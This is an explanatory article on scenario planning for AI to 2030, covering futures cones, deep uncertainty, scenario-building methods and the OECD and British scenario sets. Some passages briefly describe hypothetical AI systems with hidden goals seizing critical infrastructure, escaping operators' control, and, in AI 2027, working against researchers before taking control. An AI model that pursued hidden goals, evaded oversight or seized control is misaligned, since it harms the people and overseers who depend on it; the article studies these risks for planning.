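# Best-case, worst-case and intermediate scenarios for AI development

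## What is a scenario, and what does the cone diagram show?

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners write several accounts, called scenarios, of how events could unfold from the present, usually a good one, a bad one and some in between. They then ask how well a plan would work in each. Military strategists and an oil company developed the method between the 1950s and the 1970s. Governments now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), which has advanced quickly. Experts disagree about how AI will develop over the next few years.

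A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could go, offered for planning without a claim that it will come true. One current set is *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science). It describes its scenarios as tools for exploring uncertainty and testing policy, not as predictions, and notes that the real future may contain elements of all of them. The scenarios in a set therefore need not be mutually exclusive. An earlier British set, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, states more plainly that the purpose is to find a course of action that can withstand a range of future conditions.

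A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, that people can later score against the outcome. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) describes surveys in which experts estimate when AI will acquire certain capabilities. An expert who answers "a 50% chance by 2035" has made a forecast.

The same statement can be part of a scenario or a forecast. Suppose someone writes that in 2030 AI systems can do many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) includes almost exactly that in one of its four scenarios for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member countries on policy. In another of the scenarios, progress stops. If that happens, it will not have been a mistake to include the first scenario. A researcher who gave the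 same statement a probability of 70 per cent would have made a forecast, and would look worse if it failed. Scenario writers still run the risk that 2030 may resemble none of their scenarios.

A vision is a future that somebody wants. Avin sketches a familiar one, in which superintelligent machines, guided by human interests, eliminate disease. KnowledgeWorks' *A Tool for Exploring Plausible, Probable, Possible and Preferred Futures* distinguishes visions of what we want to bring about, which are based on our values, from pictures of what may happen to us, which are based on assumptions about trends.

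Exploratory scenarios start from the present and describe what could happen, while normative scenarios start from a judgement about what should happen and describe how to get there. Normative scenarios often use backcasting, which means working back from the wanted future to the steps that lead to it. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures took a normative approach (OECD, 2024). Its members first described desirable and undesirable futures, then looked for trajectories towards the good ones and actions that would steer away from the bad ones. A "best case" can belong to either kind of scenario, which causes some confusion. In an exploratory set, it describes how well things could go, whether or not anyone has a plan for getting there.

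The word "scenario" came into planning from the film business. Herman Kahn used it in the 1950s for imagined accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and develop. He was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Kahn had no data on past nuclear wars, so he wrote stories and checked whether each step could follow from the last. Pierre Wack brought the method into business at Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s, he and his colleagues presented managers with scenarios in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and the price rose sharply. An oil embargo began in October 1973.

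### The futures cone

The usual diagram is a cone lying on its side. The tip is the present, time runs to the right, and the cone widens because more can change in ten years than in one. Narrower cones sit inside wider ones, each representing a class of futures. The most detailed version is by Joseph Voros, an Australian foresight analyst, whose *The Futures Cone, use and history* (2017) defines each class by the verb that goes with it.

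The projected future is the single line at the centre of the cone. It represents business as usual, with the past continuing through the present into the future. Hobbs and colleagues report that the length of software task an AI system can complete half the time had doubled about every seven months. Extending that trend to 2030 would give one projected future for AI. The probable futures surround this line. They are the ones we think are "likely to" happen, usually based on current trends. A person who trusts the software trend would include cases in which it runs somewhat faster or slower.

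Plausible futures "could" happen given what we now understand about physical laws and social processes. The OECD presents all four of its scenarios as plausible and does not place them in any narrower category. Possible futures "might" happen, but only if we someday gain knowledge we do not yet have. Voros's example is warp drive.

Voros added a band beyond the possible for the preposterous, the futures that people call ridiculous or say will never happen. He had noticed how vehemently some people refuse even to discuss certain ideas, and he wanted the diagram to include them. The label is partly a compliment, because he had in mind the futurist James Dator's rule that any useful idea about the future should appear ridiculous. In an earlier post, *On examining Preposterous! futures*, he argues that people who call something impossible are usually relying on an unspoken assumption, so it is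 useful to identify the assumption and check whether it still holds. The last category, the potential, is everything after the present moment, including what nobody has imagined. Voros compares the cone to a headlight beam that is bright in the middle and fades at the edge, with the rest of the potential in the dark outside it.

He describes the classes as nested, so every probable future is also plausible and every plausible future is also possible. This works well for the possible class and those inside it, but less well for the preposterous class, since nobody would call the projected future preposterous. The preposterous region is easier to read as a ring around the possible than as a set that contains it.

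The cone's geometry matters less than Voros's remark that every class is a judgement somebody makes now. An idea about the future can therefore move from one class to another. His standard example is the 1969 Moon landing, which passed through most of the classes, from preposterous to projected, before it happened. Some developments in AI have moved faster. Hobbs and colleagues note that in 2023 AI systems scored only slightly better than chance on a test of doctoral-level science questions, and that by 2025 they outscored human experts. A careful person in 2023 could reasonably have placed that result well outside the probable.

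His other remark concerns preferable futures, those that we think "should" happen. This class is a judgement of value, while the others are mostly judgements of fact, and it can overlap with any of them, since a person may prefer the projected future, an outlandish one, or anything in between. In *Around the future in eighty worlds*, Chambers recalls that the Moon landing, usually described as a shared American dream, was opposed by civil rights activists who objected to spending millions on it while many Americans could not afford food or housing. They disputed whether it ought to happen, which evidence about rockets could not have settled. There are also futures that we think should never be allowed to happen. Best-case and worst-case scenarios for AI draw on both kinds of judgement, so they always contain somebody's values as well as an estimate of what could occur.

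Wild cards are events that are judged improbable but would greatly change the outcome. They can appear anywhere outside the probable region of the cone. Some are plausible, some seem preposterous, and some nobody has thought of yet.

Voros uses the diagram mainly to set the tone of a discussion, taking a group through the classes of futures from the inside out. People answer cautiously when he asks "What is projected to occur in the next 12 months?", and the conversation changes once he gets to what preposterously impossible things might happen.

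Several people contributed to the cone diagram. In 1978, Norman Henchey proposed four classes of future: possible, plausible, probable and preferable. Charles Taylor, writing for the US Army War College, introduced the shape with his "cone of plausibility", which covered a range of plausible futures over a stated period. It allowed for wild cards and included a smaller cone opening backwards into the past. Voros dates Taylor's cone to 1990 and Chambers to 1993, but they cite different works by Taylor, and the earlier one confirms the 1990 date. Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold put Henchey's classes into a cone in 1994, in a journal for health-care managers. Voros adapted their version for his work at Swinburne University in 2000, published on his foresight method in 2003, and had expanded the cone to seven or eight classes by 2017. The eighth was the "predicted" future, which somebody says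 will happen. He stopped using it because it tended to make people less open to the other futures.

Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, observed that people in the field often use the three terms interchangeably. Gall and colleagues (2022), in *How to visualise futures studies concepts*, compared 14 versions of the cone diagram and criticised their inconsistency. For example, KnowledgeWorks makes "possible" the widest class, while Voros has two wider classes outside it. The label "plausible" on a set of AI scenarios can therefore mean different things, so it helps to check how the writers use it. Hobbs and colleagues meant that the evidence is not strong enough to discount any of their scenarios, which is a much weaker claim than saying they are likely.

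Chambers makes a more fundamental objection, that the cone starts from a single agreed present and runs forward in straight lines. She thinks this reflects its origins in military and corporate planning, where the aim was to steer towards a chosen destination. Her objection to a single present is fair for AI, because experts disagree even about existing systems. Some hold that these systems work mainly by sophisticated memorisation, while others point to signs of real reasoning, so the two groups would start their cones from different places.

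### Two other cones

The futures cone has no units on its vertical axis and no probabilities. This is easy to forget because two better-known diagrams, both called the "cone of uncertainty", look similar and are based on numbers.

The first is the white funnel on hurricane maps. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center plot where they expect the storm's centre to be at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead, according to the center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*. Around each point they draw a circle large enough to contain two-thirds of their forecast errors at that range over the previous five years. The cone is the area that the circles sweep out. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 25 nautical miles at 12 hours, 95 at 72 hours and 200 (about 370 kilometres) at 120 hours. In the eastern Pacific, where long-range errors have been smaller, the 120-hour radius is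 138 nautical miles.

The cone's width therefore changes with the size of forecasters' recent errors. The National Hurricane Center made the Atlantic cone about 4 to 8 per cent smaller for 2026 than for 2025. The width also depends partly on how forecasters choose to draw the cone. During the 2026 season, the Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* has offered a second cone beside the official one. The second cone uses ellipses to separate errors of speed from errors of direction. It sets their axes at the 90th percentile of past errors, so the two cones can differ even when the forecast is the same.

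The second diagram, from software engineering, points the other way. Barry Boehm, who worked at the American defence contractor TRW, studied why early estimates of software costs are so poor. He argued that until a program is specified, it could be any of a range of programs with different costs. In his 1984 paper *Software Engineering Economics*, he put the range at a factor of four on either side of the estimate when a team first considers an idea. It falls to a factor of two once the team settles on a concept, to 1.5 with a specification of requirements, and to 1.25 with a validated product design. If the estimate stayed at $1 million throughout, the true cost could lie anywhere from $250,000 to $4 million at the start, and from $800,000 to $1.25 million after the product design.

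In a footnote, Boehm wrote that he had set the curve's ranges subjectively and meant them as 80 per cent limits. *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes* (Boehm, Clark and colleagues, 1995) later added data from seven products built to a loose specification and five proposals to the US Air Force. This is thin support for such a famous curve. A chapter called *The Cone of Uncertainty* traces how later writers cited Boehm's judgement as an empirical finding. It also objects to the curve's symmetry, since software projects run late far more often than early.

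Steve McConnell popularised the cone diagram, and *The Cone of Uncertainty*, from his company Construx, defends it as a best case that only skilled estimators reach. It also says that time alone does not narrow the cone. The cone narrows when the team makes decisions that remove variability, such as what the product will leave out. Without those decisions, it becomes a cloud of uncertainty that lasts to the end of the project. A software team can reduce its uncertainty this way because it controls the product, but a government has much less control over what happens with AI.

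| | Futures cone | Hurricane-track cone | Software-estimation cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Time from the present | Hours ahead, up to 120 | Stage of the project |
| Shape | Widens | Widens | Narrows |
| Basis of the width | Present-day judgement, without units | Forecast errors of the past five years | Boehm's judgement, with some later data |
| Stated probability | None | Two-thirds at each forecast time | 80 per cent |

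### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The three diagrams reflect different states of knowledge. In his classic 1921 account, the economist Frank Knight used the word "risk" only for cases in which people can put a number on the chances, by calculation or from a long record. Hurricane tracks come close to this, because forecasters have five years of comparable forecasts and can check each one against the storm's actual track within days. Under risk, a planner can weight each outcome by its probability, add up the results and compare options by their expected value. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases with no basis for putting a number on the chances. Boehm's ranges fall somewhere between the two, because his probabilities come from experience without much of a record to support them.

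Under deep uncertainty, people do not know the probabilities, or cannot agree on them or on which model of the world to use to estimate them. More data of the usual kind may not help, because people disagree about what the data mean.

*Strategy Under Uncertainty*, a 1997 article by Hugh Courtney, Jane Kirkland and Patrick Viguerie, then consultants at McKinsey, sorts the uncertainty businesses face into four levels. At the lowest level, a "clear enough future", a single forecast is good enough to plan on. The electricity demand of a data centre already under construction might qualify. The second level, "alternate futures", is a short list of distinct outcomes, as when a legislature will either pass an AI bill or reject it. At the third, a "range of futures", a few variables set the limits, but the outcome could fall anywhere within them. The computing power behind the largest AI training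 run of 2030 is an example, since chips and electricity limit it. At the highest level, "true ambiguity", planners cannot even name the limits. The shape of an economy after AI systems had overtaken people at most work probably belongs there.

AI development up to 2030 seems to fall across the upper two levels, since its inputs have a range and its consequences are closer to ambiguous. The uncertainty is deep because researchers disagree about which model links the two. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading AI systems has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and that performance has risen with scale in a regular pattern. Researchers call such patterns scaling laws, but they describe past data and theory only partly explains them. More scale could stop improving performance if current systems depend mostly on memorisation, but it might not if they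 have begun to reason. Researchers who disagree about this can therefore extend the same curve differently.

This is why the OECD paper of February 2026 contains four scenarios and no probabilities. Using information up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues judged that by 2030 AI could plausibly have levelled off near its 2025 abilities, or could broadly surpass human capabilities. The experts they consulted agreed that the evidence ruled out neither outcome, and had low confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress. A range that wide is awkward for people drafting budgets or laws, but a single forecast would hide most of it.

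The cone also makes it tempting to look only at the ends. Avin uses the biologist Drew Endy's phrase for this, "the half pipe of doom", after the skateboard ramp. People go from the utopian extreme to the dystopian one without stopping to consider the middle. The OECD's scenarios range from less capable to more capable AI, not from bad to good, but the temptation is similar. A government that prepared only for a plateau and for machines that outdo people at nearly everything would miss the two scenarios in between, one in which progress slows and one in which it carries on as before.

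## How is a set of paths built from present-day assumptions?

Writers of AI scenarios start with claims about the present, such as how fast computing power is growing or how well the United States and China get along. They then decide which claims to vary, and by how much. Four methods are common, ranging from a quick procedure that one analyst can finish alone to an exercise that takes dozens of experts several months. The choice of method affects which futures are left out, and readers of the finished scenarios cannot see which ones are missing or why.

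### The cone of plausibility

Intelligence analysts use a short procedure that shares its name with Taylor's cone. They pick a question and a date, then list the factors that shape the outcome, called drivers. For each driver, they write down one assumption about how it will behave up to that date. The baseline is the future that follows if every assumption holds. To get alternatives, they change one or more assumptions and work out what else would change. Finally, they add a wild card.

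Suppose an analyst uses four drivers to explore what AI systems will be able to do in 2030 and what will follow. The assumptions below are illustrative.

| Driver | Baseline assumption | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Clusters of AI chips keep improving at the recent rate | A shortage of chips or electricity slows growth |
| Algorithms | Researchers improve existing designs | AI systems take over most AI research |
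| Safety | Methods lag behind capability, but people contain the failures | Developers lose control of a leading system |
| International relations | The US and China compete, and chips still flow | A conflict cuts off the supply of chips |

Each baseline assumption has evidence behind it, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. On computing power, GO-Science cites an estimate that the performance of leading chip clusters has doubled every 10 months since 2020. If that continued from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, the clusters would become about 40 times as powerful. The safety assumption has weaker support, since no known method reliably makes AI systems follow their operators' intentions. Together, the four assumptions lead to a 2030 in which AI does most of the work that people now do remotely at a computer, people still direct it, and a few companies own the best systems.

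In the first alternative, the analyst starts by changing only the assumption about international relations, so that a conflict around Taiwan stops its chip exports. Taiwan makes over 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, so the assumption about computing power also fails. Progress slows, and smaller developers have time to catch up. In the second alternative, AI systems take over most AI research. People then have less time to test each system before the next one arrives, so it is hard to keep assuming that they contain the failures. In both cases, changing one assumption forces the analyst to change another, and working out these knock-on effects is most of the value of the exercise.

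For the wild card, the analyst could borrow from GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which describes a set that the office built in 2023 and suggests wild cards for each major uncertainty. In one, hackers break into the leading AI company and its most advanced models become available to anyone with the resources to run them. In another, a superintelligence arrives that outdoes all humans at all tasks, which the office considered possible but unlikely by 2030. One of the five main scenarios in the set of June 2026 is only slightly weaker than the superintelligence wild card: AI systems improve themselves and outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029.

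The procedure is fast, and it puts the assumptions in writing so that colleagues can criticize them. Its main weakness is that everything starts from the baseline, so if the analyst left out an important driver there, it will be missing from the alternatives too. The table above, for instance, doesn't cover whether people want to use AI. The procedure also doesn't require the analyst to consider every combination of assumptions. Four drivers with two possible assumptions each give 16 combinations, and the analyst has looked at three.

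### The two-by-two grid

Writers who use a grid rank the drivers by importance and by uncertainty, and keep two that score high on both. They define two contrasting outcomes for each driver and cross them to form four cells, each of which becomes a scenario. None of the four is a baseline, or expected future.

*The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, arranges its scenarios along two axes. The first is the speed of progress. Progress is fast if automated research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous, general-purpose AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. It is gradual if capabilities level off and companies settle for narrower systems built for particular uses. The second axis is concentration, which ranges from a single dominant actor leading development to several actors competing.

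The think tank's five core scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Plateau belongs in the gradual, dispersed cell. In this scenario, developers run out of good training data, agents lose track during long tasks, businesses need years to adopt the technology, and investors lose interest. Progress in Big AI is also on the gradual side, but a few dominant companies tighten their hold on the market. The other three scenarios are all fast and only two cells remain, so at least two of them must differ in something other than the axes.

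Cooperation between governments is one such factor. The think tank estimates that the automation of AI research follows the same course in Arms Race and Diplomacy up to 2027. A major AI incident then slows development in Diplomacy, while the rivalry between states keeps escalating in Arms Race. A reader with only the grid could not tell the two scenarios apart before they diverged.

Two axes also work best when they are independent, and these may not be. Experts whom GO-Science consulted in 2023 thought that very capable AI would most naturally go with control by a few large companies, because it would need vast amounts of data and computing power. They thought slow progress would let start-ups and open-source developers catch up. If they were right, speed and concentration tend to rise together, and two of the four cells describe less natural worlds than the other two. Those worlds may still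 deserve a scenario, but the grid presents all four cells in the same way, so readers cannot see which ones are less natural.

The grid's main advantage is that it is easy to remember. The Centre for Future Generations uses it mainly to guide readers, because its scenarios came from a process with nine variables.

### Morphological analysis

Writers who want to keep more than two variables can use morphological analysis. They list the possible values of each variable, generate every combination, and remove the inconsistent ones. The British scenarios are the best-documented example for AI.

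GO-Science built its first set quickly, in time for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, with input from more than 70 experts. Staff started with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five critical ones: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. An uncertainty was critical if it mattered greatly and its outcome was unknown. For each, staff defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Access, for example, could be controlled, with large companies owning most of the leading systems, or open, with many start-ups and open-source developers. The office admitted that limiting each uncertainty to two outcomes was an unrealistic simplification, but accepted this to keep the numbers manageable.

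Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Staff can check outcomes two at a time instead of judging each combination as a whole. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair can turn out in four ways, so there are 40 comparisons to make. If staff decide that two outcomes cannot occur together, they strike out the eight combinations that contain both. This makes the method efficient, but one doubtful judgement can remove a quarter of the possible futures.

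The comparisons left 13 combinations. The experts then voted, and five became scenarios because they seemed sufficiently diverse and interesting. That is a reasonable way to choose material for a workshop, but the mix of futures in the final set doesn't show how likely any of them is.

One example of a combination that fails is a world with higher capability, open access, safer systems, lower use and higher global cooperation. The example is invented, not taken from the office's own rejections, but it uses the links that the office's experts considered strongest.

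| Pair in the invented world | What the experts linked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Higher capability, open access | Higher capability with controlled access | Clash |
| Higher capability, safer systems | Higher capability with less safe systems | Clash |
| Higher capability, lower use | No strong link | Undecided |
| Higher capability, higher cooperation | Higher capability with lower cooperation | Clash |
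| Open access, safer systems | Open access with less safe systems | Clash |
| Open access, lower use | Open access with lower use | Fit |
| Open access, higher cooperation | Higher cooperation with controlled access | Clash |
| Safer systems, lower use | Safer systems with higher use | Clash |
| Safer systems, higher cooperation | Safer systems with higher cooperation | Fit |
| Lower use, higher cooperation | Higher cooperation with higher use | Clash |

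Seven of the ten pairs clash. Anyone writing this scenario would have to explain why people avoid AI systems that are powerful, safe and open to all, in a world where governments work well together. Participants in an impact-mapping session would probably drop the scenario.

The links are only tendencies, and a writer who tries hard enough can sometimes make an unlikely pair plausible by adding a mechanism. One of the five scenarios of 2023, Unpredictable Advanced AI, combines high capability with open access. In it, shortages of chips and data hold back the big companies, while open-source developers link several narrow systems into highly capable agents that need much less computing power. The big companies take a few weeks to catch up, which is long enough for serious damage.

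#### What the Centre for Future Generations removed

The Centre for Future Generations used the same method between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team listed 25 parameters and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. It rejected several others because they were either "upstream", acting mostly through other parameters, or "downstream", resulting mostly from them. A global recession, for example, was upstream because it would affect AI by reducing investment. Job losses were downstream because they would depend on how autonomous AI became.

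Each of the nine parameters was a yes-or-no question with a definition. For example, the answer for automated AI research was yes if AI agents could make the whole research process at least three times as fast, whether or not anyone used them that way. This gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team checked pairs and triplets of answers and discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They grouped the remaining combinations into about ten main narratives, which 20 outside experts then helped to revise.

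The team most clearly rejected scenarios that combined an escalating arms race between the US and China with no automated AI research. It reasoned that governments would be unlikely to treat AI as a top security priority unless automated research was producing explosive gains. Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations of answers, and ruling out this one pair of answers removes 128 of them.

Calling this pair inconsistent seems too strong. Under the team's definition, an arms race requires both governments to launch large projects to outpace each other, for instance with investments of more than $10 billion. Governments could do that because they expect automated research or fear that the other side will achieve it first. GO-Science kept a fairly similar combination in its 2026 set, in a scenario where AI progress slows and the world still splits into American and Chinese spheres with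 frequent cyberattacks between states. The definitions differ somewhat, but two careful teams using the same method came close to opposite conclusions. Teams in these exercises often call a combination incoherent because participants found it hard to believe.

The Centre for Future Generations also ruled out a world with a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no international agreement on AI safety. A clear front-runner is at least a year ahead of all its competitors. In its list of parameters, the team defines a narrow lead as the top American developer being less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one, but in explaining the rejection, it describes the lead as at least a year. The list must be right, because a lead of at least a year would be compatible with a clear front-runner.

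With the correct definition, an American company cannot be the clear front-runner and also have a narrow lead. The team made an exception for worlds with an agreement because an international project could be a year ahead of both countries' companies. But a Chinese company could also be a year ahead. The Americans would then be behind, and so less than a year ahead. Read literally, the rule also removes this world, which may have seemed far-fetched to the team at the time but involves no contradiction.

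The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) exist without large-scale misuse. They did so because misuse mattered more to policymakers and to keep the set small, not because they thought this combination unlikely. This is a defensible choice for a planning tool, but a reader who noticed how often open models lead to disaster in the finished scenarios might mistake that pattern for a finding. GO-Science similarly left out largely benign futures in 2023 because it wanted scenarios that would give policymakers problems to solve.

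Experts later restored some of the variety that filtering had removed. The first draft of Arms Race assumed that the rivalry would end in acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that states might act more cautiously and remain in a long standoff, and the team wrote both endings. The release of competitive Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, led to a new ending for Take-off in which several countries share the lead. Both changes concerned what happens after the conditions in the table of combinations are in place, so neither came from the table.

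Morphological analysis in general has this limit, because a combination describes the state of the world at one date. Its consistency doesn't guarantee a believable route to it from the present, so the writers have to find that route separately.

### The British scenarios of 2026

For the set published in June 2026, GO-Science worked with Britain's AI Security Institute and Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It kept the 2023 uncertainties with some changes. The main change was to make labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, because reviewers thought the office had mixed up how widely people use AI with how it affects their jobs.

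Staff also replaced the two outcomes for each uncertainty with scores from 1 to 5, where 1 and 5 mark the plausible extremes for 2030. Six uncertainties with five scores each would give 15,625 combinations, but staff developed the new scenarios mostly by revising the old ones. The office kept three of the 2023 scenarios under new names, merged two into Take-Off, and added Augmented Growth to better balance risks and opportunities.

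| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In **Slow Burn**, progress slows after 2028 because of limits on computing power, specialised data and current designs. AI writes nearly all code, but people still have to step in occasionally. A fall in the AI market in 2028 temporarily holds back economic growth. Firms adopt AI about as gradually as they adopted electricity in the early twentieth century, and most job losses are in junior roles.

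In **Open Frontier**, AI reaches the same level of capability, but conflict has disrupted the supply of chips. Cheap open-weight models come close to the best private ones, and businesses in the most exposed sectors use them heavily, as do criminals and hostile states. Some AI systems escape their operators' control and cause service outages. China becomes the main supplier outside the US and Europe.

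In **Augmented Growth**, AI can do most tasks a remote worker can do, including some that would take an experienced person a month or longer. Law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most decisions. Dangerous incidents earlier in the decade have pushed allied countries to agree on safety standards. About half of businesses have adopted AI, real wages are rising, and unemployment is stable.

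In **Transformation Economy**, AI gains the same abilities from 2029, and two American companies control the leading systems. Firms automate many remote jobs instead of expanding. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of the workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. Much of the profit leaves the UK, and weaker consumer spending cancels out most of the expected growth.

In **Take-Off**, AI systems automate AI research, which accelerates progress. From 2029, they outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The US and China are in an arms race, so both neglect safety. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training and now controls critical infrastructure. The economy grows rapidly, but most of the gains go to asset owners.

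The scores should not be taken too precisely. Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution in its own description, but 2 in the office's list of changes since 2023. Scores can also change to fit a scenario's story. The scenario that became Take-Off went from 4 to 1 on safety, largely because the office merged it with another scenario and wanted to make the risk of losing control clearer.

Only one scenario in the table scores above 3 for capability, and it has the lowest possible scores for security and cooperation. None of the five has extremely capable AI that people manage to control. GO-Science leaves out action by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies against the scenarios, and it says that better futures are possible with the right intervention. Still, anyone who reads the five as a full range could conclude that very capable AI must go badly, which GO-Science did not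 set out to show.

### Branching storylines

In the last method, writers start with one path rather than a table of endpoints. They follow it in detail until they reach an important choice or event, then continue the story in more than one way. The best-known AI example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors wrote it in instalments, asking at each stage what would happen next. They drew on trends in computing power, comments from experts and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants acted out the decisions of companies and governments.

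In the story, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own AI research while a Chinese competitor tries to catch up. In autumn 2027, the company's researchers find evidence that their newest system is working against them, and a committee must decide whether to keep using it. If the committee carries on, AI systems eventually take control and kill nearly everyone. If it slows down, researchers build systems whose reasoning they can follow, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power. The authors wrote the catastrophic ending first, then added the other because they also wanted to describe a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. A later section compares the early part of the story with actual events.

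Writing a path as a story means finding a cause for every step. A table can simply list "high capability, low cooperation", but the writer of a story has to say who breaks off the talks and why. A story is also much easier to argue with, because a critic can point to the month in which it goes wrong.

The drawback is that both endings depend on everything before the choice. If a path has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole path has a chance of about 35 per cent. *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps. A reader who doubts that AI will soon automate AI research disagrees with the story well before the committee meets, so neither ending is of much use to them.

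The Centre for Future Generations combined branching with its other methods, giving each of its five core scenarios two endings. One scenario, Plateau, splits in 2027, when a fictional company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt to revive progress with a training run that uses five times as much computing power as any previous public model. In one ending the results are modest, investors leave, and AI becomes a cheap and ordinary tool. In the other the run succeeds, a rival releases an open-weight model of similar ability, outsiders remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. People have important decisions to make in the second ending, but the split itself depends on whether a training run works, rather than on a committee's decision as in *AI 2027*.

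These sets also share some authors and advisers. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland advised the Centre for Future Generations, and the OECD authors Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty also contributed. Hobbs later advised on or reviewed the 2026 set for GO-Science. So when several sets contain a similar scenario, such as an arms race that leads to a loss of control, their agreement is weaker evidence than if the teams had worked separately.

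### Do the paths branch socially?

Whichever of these methods they use, scenario writers often decide first how capable AI will be in each year, then add the effects on jobs, politics and daily life. The resulting set can include many technical paths but only one social outcome for each level of capability. One objection is that two societies with the same AI could use it very differently, and what people decide could in turn change how the technology develops.

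The Centre for Future Generations is open to this objection because of how it chose its nine parameters. It left out job losses because they were downstream, so it did not treat them as a separate source of variation. It also left out public backlash, an upstream factor it defined as more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to stop AI progress completely. Both subjects can still appear in the stories, but neither has a scenario of its own.

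The British set of 2026 does better because its five scenarios follow only three paths for capability, two of which have two social outcomes each. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy describe what AI can do in almost the same words. But in Augmented Growth, firms use AI to produce more and unemployment stays stable, while in Transformation Economy they use it to replace people and unemployment climbs to recession levels. The separate score for labour displacement makes this difference easy to see. Political events can also affect capability, as in Open Frontier, where a conflict between states disrupts the supply of chips and slows AI down.

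It is only a partial answer, however. Take-Off has a single social outcome, although social outcomes are where people's choices might matter most. GO-Science says its framing is "techno-political" and none of the six uncertainties focuses explicitly on wider effects on society, such as loneliness or the quality of work. It also thinks public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, but it doesn't score trust separately. In several scenarios, people protest and populist parties campaign against AI. But the office assumes throughout that neither regulation nor a public backlash prevents the scenarios from unfolding, so voters don't halt AI development in any of the five futures.

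## How are the paths turned into numbers?

Drawing a scenario as a curve requires a measurable quantity, its value today, and a rule for how it will change. The four scenarios in the OECD paper of February 2026 have all three, and the rules are simple enough to check by hand. Hobbs and colleagues also contributed the scenarios to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks.

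### What does the time horizon measure?

The OECD team measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. The measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, mostly on software and research tasks. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each task, runs the AI system on all the tasks, and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% chance of success.

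The curve is a logistic one. If T is the human time for a task and h is the system's 50% horizon, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/T))).

When T equals h, the chance is one half. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for the software tasks, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one in favour, and it takes about 2.3 halvings of task length to get there from even odds. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a fifth of the 50% horizon. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, fits this well, with 137 minutes at 50% and 26 minutes at 80%. (The OECD paper also has a figure of 217 minutes for GPT-5, which looks like a slip for 2 hours 17 minutes.)

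A four-hour horizon refers to four hours of human labour, explains one of the researchers who developed the measure, writing for METR (2026). People often take it to mean more, but it doesn't show how long a system can work alone, because AI systems usually finish tasks much faster than people. It isn't a safe limit for delegation either, because a system fails half of the tasks at its 50% horizon and some work is only worth automating at 98% success or better. METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its present tasks. It would need about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, and the original study had about 170 in total.

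The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, partly because the systems perceive images poorly. The software tasks are mostly self-contained and well defined, and none involves going back and forth with a person. Most human projects that last for months need collaboration, so it's not clear what a horizon of several months would mean for office work.

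### Nine scores for each scenario

The OECD team scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on nine capability indicators, with 5 meaning roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
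| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
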